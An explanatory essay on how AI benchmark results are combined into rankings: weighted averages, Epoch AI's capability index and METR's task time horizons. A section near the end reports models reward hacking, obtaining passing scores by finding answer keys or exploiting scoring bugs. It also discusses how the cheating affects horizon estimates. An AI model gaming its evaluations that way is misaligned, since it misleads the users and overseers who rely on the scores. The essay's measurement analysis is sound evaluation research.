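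Index builders include varied tests so that the index covers more than one ability, but the more varied the tests are, the more the ranking depends on the weights. An index can be stable because its tests all rank models the same way, in which case most of the tests add little. However, these results come from a search for the worst case, in which some tasks could lose 99% of their weight, and nobody would choose such weights by accident.

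### How often the leader changes

Random weights give a better idea of how an ordinary disagreement about weights would affect the verdict. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks for 4,576 models. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and checked whether the leader under equal weights stayed on top. They repeated this for several degrees of spread in the weights. The left column of the table gives each weight's standard deviation around the equal share of 16.7%, derived from the distribution they used.

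| Spread of each weight | Leader changed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% of draws |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

The second row is the most relevant to real arguments about weights. Two reasonable people could easily differ by 7 points on how much mathematics should count, and a disagreement of that size changes which model comes first about one time in five. In the third row, where every set of weights was equally likely, 23 different models came first at least once. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

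I expect a crowded table like this one to exaggerate the problem, because many of the models are variants of one another and a change of leader may mean little change in quality.

 

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Even so, when Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. When they kept only three benchmarks, chosen to overlap as little as possible, just five of the original top ten remained. Dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so it is unsurprising that this changes the ranking more than a modest adjustment does. The decision to include a test may therefore matter more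 than whether it later gets a weight of 15% or 20%.

### Missing and repeated scores

An index's published weights apply in full only to models with a complete set of scores. Suppose the developer of the invented new model never publishes its score for resistance to malicious instructions, and an index with equal weights averages whatever scores are available. The new model's average rises from 81.67 to 82.5, so it beats the old model instead of tying with it. Coding now has half of the weight for the new model and a third for the old one.

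Gaps like this are normal in scores that developers report themselves. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected such scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and only 10.3% of the possible results existed. They also considered the opposite problem, where a test appears more than once and so gets extra weight. In one case, adding outside measurements of thirteen benchmarks already on the list raised those benchmarks' share of the weight from 34% to 44%.

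To measure how duplicate benchmarks affect rankings, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark and refitted their index, doing this for each of eight benchmarks. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places. When benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight, the average fell to 0.63 places, although one model still moved 44 places.

Missing scores undid the improvement. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved by 0.76 places under the sharing rule and 0.68 under equal weights. The sharing rule gives the original and its four copies each a fifth of the weight meant for one test, so if a model has a score only on the original, that test counts for a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin cut the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks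 it has scores on. But models missing different scores then have different weights, so there is no single exchange rate to publish.

The sharing rule made rankings more stable, but Lin and Lin found no clear evidence that it predicted models' results on unseen benchmarks better than equal weights did. The rule also does not account for whether a subject matters. It gives a benchmark more weight if few others resemble it, and a test may be unusual because hardly anyone needs it.

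### Counting conversations or counting benchmarks

As with RoboDojo's tasks and dimensions, "equal weights" can mean two things. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models treat the people who talk to them. It drew 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks, ran 48,540 conversations with simulated users, and used another AI model to judge the conversations. Positive criteria cover helpful behavior, such as encouraging a student to reason for herself, and negative ones cover harmful behavior the model should avoid, such as encouraging emotional dependence.

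Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated the averages twice, first weighting every conversation equally and then weighting every benchmark equally. The difference is large because two benchmarks, which supply 183 of the 349 negative criteria, have 52% of the weight in the first calculation and 8% in the second.

On positive criteria, the ten models ranked in the same order both ways. On negative criteria, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last, but GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. Leaving out either of the two large benchmarks also reversed the order of Terra and Luna on positive criteria. Terra's lead was only 0.2 points, well within the uncertainty, so that reversal is weak evidence. On negative criteria, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed first whichever single benchmark was left out.

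### Do correlated scores make weights unimportant?

The choice of weights may matter little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, an index that weights them equally has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with either score alone. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, where ρ is 0.96, this gives 0.99, so moving from an even split to putting all the weight on one of them would hardly change the ranking.

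Several benchmark builders have tried other weights on their own results, and the rankings they report changed little. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026), which tests how well models add logging statements to code, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first under all 512 weightings tried. *CogArena* (2026), which puts models through psychology experiments, found the same order under four weightings. In *StoreBench* (2026), where models run a simulated online shop, the top four models and the bottom one kept their places under three weightings, and only two closely matched models in the middle swapped.

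*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of whether models adjust how they express certainty when asked, found that the same four models led under every rule tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Even when the order is stable, the gaps between models can change. In *StoreBench*, the gap between first and last was 0.28 under one weighting and 0.39 under another, which would matter to anyone using the figures for a price index.

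So the objection holds for broad rankings of success scores, where the models differ a lot and the tests measure similar things. It is weaker when models are close, as many are to their successors. Sha and Zhao also found that benchmarks overlap less among the best models. They calculated an effective number of dimensions for the six benchmarks, which would be 1 if all six ranked models identically and 6 if they were unrelated. It was 1.4 among fairly strong models and 2.5 among the strongest.

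Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on mathematics and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference largely to size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests and the full list contains models of every size. With a correlation of −0.64, the formula above gives only 0.42, so an equal-weight index would be a poor guide to either ability.

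Agreement is less likely once an index includes cost, because using a larger model or letting it think longer often raises both its success rate and its cost. Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting among three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, but voting among one measure of accuracy, running time and length of output did so only 81% of the time. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B the highest weighted score, 0.776, but the much cheaper Gemma 4 E4B reached 0.758, so a buyer who cares about cost could easily prefer it.

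Fabrication rates and security also don't necessarily improve when a model succeeds at more tasks. A model that answers more questions instead of declining may get more right and also fabricate more. Claude Opus 5, for example, was more accurate than its predecessor but had a higher hallucination rate. A model that is better at following instructions might also be better at following an attacker's, unless it has learned to distinguish them from legitimate ones. These are reasons to check whether fabrication and security correlate with success instead of assuming that they do, though the correlation could turn out to be high.

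In ImpactBench, the models' rankings on helpful and harmful behaviour had a correlation of 0.94, but the order of Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 still depends on the weights. Opus 5 scored 71.5% on positive criteria and 59.8% on negative ones, while Grok 4.6 scored 70.5% and 64.3%. In a weighted average of the two scores, Opus 5 ranks higher only if positive criteria have more than 82% of the weight.

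## Ability scales estimated from many tests

A weighted average needs someone to choose the weights, and it becomes unreliable when models have taken different tests. Schools have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams, since 60% on a hard paper may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Educational testers handle this with *item response theory*, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of answers. Ability is *latent*, meaning nobody observes it directly, so the estimate is the value that best explains the answers.

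Epoch AI applies this idea to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the research, but Epoch AI runs the index independently. The formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

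C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Take an easy test with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 4, both with a steepness of 1.

| Ability C | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 4) |
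|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Raising ability from 2 to 3 increases the score on the easy test from 88% to 95% and on the hard test from 12% to 27%. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds 3 points on the easy test but 23 on the hard one.

A benchmark's steepness determines how quickly it goes from too hard to too easy as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of about 145 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI is much steeper. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

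### Fitting the formula to incomplete data

*Rosetta Stone* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. It then adjusted them all at once to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

The fit can skip missing scores instead of filling them in because some models have taken several of the same tests. Suppose an old model has taken only the easy test above and scored 73%, while a new one has taken only the hard test and scored 27%. Averaging the available scores would put the old model far ahead. But if a third model scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, the tests are 4 units apart in difficulty, given a steepness of 1. The old model then has an ability of 1 and the new one 3.

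This works only with enough such links, so *Rosetta Stone* dropped models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The current ECI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is compatible with a wide range of abilities.

A developer can hide a model's weakness by not reporting the scores that reveal it, as with an average of the available scores. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and it tries to reduce this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

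### Anchors and uncertainty

The scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every steepness. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is not twice as capable as a model at 80, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

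In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page, this gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates". A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

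These intervals reflect the noise in the scores, assuming that the formula is right and the set of benchmarks is suitable. They don't cover the possibility that models have several distinct abilities, or that a different set would have ranked the models differently.

### Weights that nobody chose

Nobody at Epoch AI decides how many points of mathematics make up for a lost point of coding. The exchange rate comes out of the fit, and it changes as models improve. In the original least-squares version, if we hold the difficulties and steepnesses fixed, an extra point on a benchmark moves a model's estimated ability in proportion to

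α × p × (1 − p)

where p is the expected score. This is the slope of the S-curve at the model's ability. In the example, a model with an ability of 2 gains equally from a point on either test. At an ability of 3, one point on the hard test counts as much as 4.4 points on the easy one, and at 5 it counts as much as about 30.

The Bayesian version accounts for scores being less noisy near 0% and 100%. If two tests are equally steep and noisy, a small gain near the top of the easy one now counts about as much as the same gain on the hard one. But the easy test is nearly saturated, and its score can rise by only 3 points between abilities of 3 and 4, so the hard test still supplies most of the evidence.

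Epoch AI says the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks "that carry the most signal". Like Hudson's weights, these weights do not depend on whether a test measures anything important.

The choice of benchmarks determines what the estimated ability means. If most of the tests involve mathematics and reasoning, C mainly measures ability in mathematics and reasoning. *Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that its selection of benchmarks probably leans that way. It also notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which is a judgement about what should count even without percentage weights. The index leaves out speed and price.

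*Rosetta Stone* tested its choice of benchmarks in two ways. First, it dropped random groups of benchmarks, which hardly changed the typical estimate of yearly progress. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few particular tests, but it might not reveal a bias in the whole set. If most of the benchmarks are mathematical, for example, most of those in a random selection usually will be too. Second, it compared benchmarks on which major developers had published results with benchmarks they had ignored. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of similar size, so this is weak evidence that developers had tuned their models to particular tests.

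Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so results for other models can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and steepness. A model's ECI may then shift even if its own scores haven't changed, and two closely matched models could swap places. The ECI avoids hand-set weights, but it doesn't satisfy Arrow's condition that the order of two models should not depend on other models.

### Is there one general ability?

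The formula gives each model a single ability. This simplification is reasonable if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything else, which is largely true. *Rosetta Stone* found that the fitted abilities explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

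Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined these leftovers using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the benchmarks, as we would expect if there were a general ability.

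The second component had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. It was only borderline distinguishable from noise. The analysis also estimated missing scores from the results of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

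Scores might rise together because of one general ability or because developers work on every skill at once. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

The difference between the deep and contingent worlds hardly matters for ranking existing models on familiar tests, but it matters much more for inferring performance on a skill the tests don't cover. A high ECI is good evidence that a model will do well on such a skill in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world that depends on whether the developer happened to train for it.

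In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks Sha and Zhao had reweighted. They compared several ways of explaining the models' answers to individual questions, which give more detail than the benchmark totals in the ECI. They tested each explanation on held-out answers by measuring how often it gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. An explanation based on one general ability did so 90% of the time, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%.

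Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general factor is real and stable but that the assumption of a single dimension is "untenable". When they ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as size and tuning, about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This suggests that one dimension is still a useful approximation, but less so for ranking the leading models.

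They also found signs of a trade-off between skills. After accounting for general ability, models set up to follow instructions in a chat format did much better on an instruction-following test but tended to do worse on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, though the MuSR result was less consistent. Most of these models are small or variants of one another, so the trade-off may not hold for the strongest models.

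Studies of this kind don't agree on how many abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors with an analysis by Ilić that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. An analysis can't find a factor that none of its benchmarks measures.

### Adding people to the scale

Human test results are harder to fit with a single dimension. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. If each test-taker has one ability and every benchmark has a positive steepness, the formula predicts the same ranking on every test, so no choice of values can fit both results.

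A version fitted in August 2026 gives each person or model four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities replaces C in the formula. Judging by the benchmarks that defined them, the four abilities seem to be abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering. This version predicted scores left out of the fitting considerably better than a single ability did. The leading models ranked above every human group on scientific knowledge but below experts on puzzles.

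The extra dimensions required extra assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores existed. Without those assumptions, repeated runs on the same data produced different sets of abilities. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. Another was that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last, unless the data showed otherwise. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

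The assumption about new releases is a problem for measuring progress because, where scores are scarce, some of the estimated improvement comes from the assumption rather than from test results. No leading model had taken the tests that best defined older question-answering, so the leading models' estimates for that ability came largely from the assumptions. Ranking two models by four abilities instead of one also requires weights again, unless one model is at least as good as the other on all four.

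### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Suppose the best ECI rises by ten points one year and ten the next. We can say that AI improved equally in both years only if ten points represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. A thermometer has this property, since the rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. Exam marks generally don't, because a pupil who goes from 40% to 60% may have learned more or less than one who goes from 60% to 80%, depending on which questions were in the exam.

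*AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* makes this objection to most AI benchmarks and argues that combining them probably doesn't solve it. Their distortions may not cancel out, because test builders are under similar pressures. For example, when tests can't distinguish between the leading models, people have a reason to build new ones that can. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

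A latent scale has a further problem, which more data of the same kind can't fix. Define A = e^C and K = e^D. The ECI formula then becomes

expected score = A^α / (A^α + K^α)

This version predicts exactly the same scores for every model on every benchmark, so we can't use benchmark results to decide which scale is right. But abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first scale become 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6 on the second, which makes steady progress look explosive. Any other transformation that keeps the models in order also leaves the predictions unchanged, if we rewrite the curve to match. So equal steps in the ECI are equal because of how Epoch AI wrote the formula.

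One defence of the usual version is that its steps have a definite meaning. On any one benchmark, ten ECI points always multiply the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same factor. But that factor differs between benchmarks, and is about 2.2 for WeirdML and 8 for ARC-AGI. It also describes success on test questions, which isn't the same as ability, since someone who doubles her odds of answering a mathematics question correctly hasn't necessarily become twice as good at mathematics.

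The shape of the curve is also a choice. *Rosetta Stone* found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve. On the S-curve, going from 50% to 73% is the same improvement as going from 88% to 95%. On the straight line, the first improvement is more than three times as large. The long-run trend would probably look similar with either shape, because benchmarks of many difficulties overlap, but the gap between two particular releases might change noticeably.

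Steepness is meant to correct for differences in how sharply tests separate models. If new benchmarks spread the leading models further apart, a higher steepness for those benchmarks can account for the wider gaps without implying faster progress. This correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark's curve can take any rising shape, we can use the scores to rank models by ability but not to measure how far apart they are.

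### Epoch AI's case for the index

Epoch AI accepts part of this criticism. It says that an ECI value means nothing in isolation and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it. But it also says that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The two rises are equal in the formula's own units, but fitting more benchmark scores won't show whether they are equally impressive.

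The case for having an index at all is stronger. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A single test can therefore compare models only for the short period when they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. *Rosetta Stone* gives the example of FrontierMath, on which GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% even though GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks. Linking tests of different difficulty makes it possible to compare early models with recent ones. It is also cheap, because it uses existing scores and doesn't require people to vote on answers.

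The resulting order is plausible. For instance, GPT-5 ranks above o3, which matches most users' experience. The estimated abilities also correlate with a measure outside the basket, the length of task that models could complete. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data to check. This is a reason to prefer the combined ability to a typical single test, although the comparison covered only software-related tasks.

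The transformations described above all preserve the order of the models, so the objection about the vertical axis does not affect the ECI's rankings, even for models that never took the same test. The objection applies to claims about the size of the gap between models. It also applies to claims about the speed of progress, because they depend on comparing gaps.

### When one skill gets worse

Suppose an index has ten tests, each with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1. An old model with an ability of 2 scores 50% on each. Its successor scores 73% on nine tests but only 40% on the tenth, which tests chart reading.

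If the difficulties and steepnesses stay fixed, the least-squares estimate of the new model's ability is 2.83. It would have been 2.88 if chart reading had stayed at 50%, so the ten-point drop lowers the estimate by 0.05 units, compared with a total gain of 0.83. At an ability of 2.83, the formula predicts about 70% on every test. The model's actual chart score is 40%, and the 30-point gap is a *residual*, the part of a score that the estimated ability doesn't explain.

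The residual remains in the data, and *Rosetta Stone* used large residuals to find that Claude models were unusually good at coding. But the published index doesn't include residuals. Someone who sees only the rise from 2 to 2.83 would expect the new model to be better at reading charts, but it is worse. The ECI's interval doesn't show this either, because it describes uncertainty about the model's overall ability, not the range of its skills.

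If models keep getting worse at one skill while improving elsewhere, the fit may give the test of that skill less influence. The current ECI doesn't allow a benchmark's steepness to be negative, so the formula cannot represent a test on which more able models do worse. The closest fit is a steepness near zero with a high level of noise, which means the test hardly affects any model's ECI. One of the 38 benchmarks in *Rosetta Stone*, DeepResearch Bench, was scored on the accuracy of citations. If each new generation of models cited sources less accurately while improving at everything else, the fit would tend to give that benchmark little influence, and the ECI would keep rising.

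## Task length and text prediction as single measures

Weighted averages and the ECI both combine several benchmarks, so they need a way to decide how much each benchmark counts. Two other measures each use one natural unit instead. METR, a research organisation, expresses a model's ability as hours of human work, and OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Neither measure requires anyone to decide how many points in physics a point in coding is worth, but someone still has to choose the tasks or texts and decide how to count them.

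### Converting success rates into hours

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. The model makes six attempts at each task. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models typically finish a successful attempt several times faster than people do.

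METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of h in place of ability and the logarithm of t in place of difficulty. The ECI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people on the tasks.

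Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor, which determines how far apart the horizons for different success rates are. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Between the 80% and 50% horizons, the odds of success fall from four to one to even over about 3.4 doublings of task length, so each doubling cut the odds by about a third. If each doubling had cut them by two thirds and the 50% horizon had been the same, the 80% horizon would have been about two hours.

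Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and completed some long ones, so its success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. This shallow curve explains the large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had ever recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. Whether it counted as a big advance therefore depended on which success rate people used.

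The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is an arbitrary and low bar, and that a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. Answering a similar question, METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but this probably reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

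A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from the horizon which group her task belongs to.

### The weights inside a time horizon

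METR's tasks come in families of closely related problems, and a large family could dominate the result. To limit this, METR's original paper, from March 2025, divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times as much if all tasks were weighted equally or the same if all families were. The square root is a compromise between the two kinds of equal weighting that gave different rankings in ImpactBench.

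The choice of tasks can matter more. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new testing software. It considers the new suite an improvement but says the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

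The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take people eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. For measured times, METR averages only the successful attempts, so the average may leave out people who found the task too difficult. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

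These errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same proportion, so are all the horizons, and the growth rate is unchanged. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for those tasks too short relative to the others and could affect the doubling time.

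A further problem with using minutes to measure ability, rather than work, is that equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made tasks hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

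Estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but the best models complete most of METR's tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

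### How to score cheating

Sometimes a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR searches for such runs using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to re-score them.

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The last two figures are far above the 16-hour limit, so they are not reliable measurements, but they do show that the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

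Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It completes four honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we drop the runs where it cheated and 70% if cheating counts as success.

Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. For a customer who wanted working software, a run with cheating is a failure. But counting it as a failure may underestimate what the model can do, because it might have completed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when stuck. Someone worried about a model that outwits its overseers might treat a clever exploit as evidence of a dangerous ability, though not of ability at the intended task.

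Reporting the result in hours does not settle whether cheating should count as success or failure. That is the same kind of decision as setting an exchange rate between success and faults. If cheating counts as failure, a model can improve its horizon by becoming more honest, even if it gets no better at programming. But if it counts as success, a more honest model may appear less capable than its predecessor.

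### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new estimates based on a revised set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures for Sol equals more than 16 months of progress.

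According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's update still measured difficulty by human completion time. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that were more open-ended. Some of the open-ended tasks tested judgement that matters for automating AI research.

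Models did worse on these tasks. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the second suggests that models are improving at this task too.

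One possible reason for the weaker results is that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. A program can test whether code runs, but it can't easily test whether a new research direction is worth pursuing. The growth in time horizons comes mainly from work that a computer can check. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so we can't assume that judgement is also doubling every 3.6 months, or even that it makes sense to describe judgement as doubling.

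### Horizons on real work

The tasks in METR's main suite are deliberately clean. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Witkin argues that they are too contrived to reveal much about real work, and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes.

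METR also warns that its task times are for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee could do many of the tasks faster. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam tried to estimate the size of this gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. He estimates that the horizon on internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, is 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. He compares these estimates with horizons predicted from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate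 for Google.

Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure in the models' favour, raising it to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the models' tools. He also notes that METR expected experts to be faster than its testers, perhaps by as much as ten times. Even if that explains a factor of ten, gaps of about three and four times remain.

However, part of these gaps could be an error in the prediction rather than a difference between tests and real work. The gaps imply predicted horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. Both predictions come from extending a correlation, and both are longer than the highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's tests, which is 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Using 4 hours instead reduces the gaps to about 15 and 27 times, though these may be underestimates because newer models are probably better than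 Mythos Preview.

The gap may also depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work is probably far longer than 16 minutes. Comparing horizons at 80% gives more weight to the easy tasks that models still fail. This is useful to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, but less useful to someone who can easily discard the failures.

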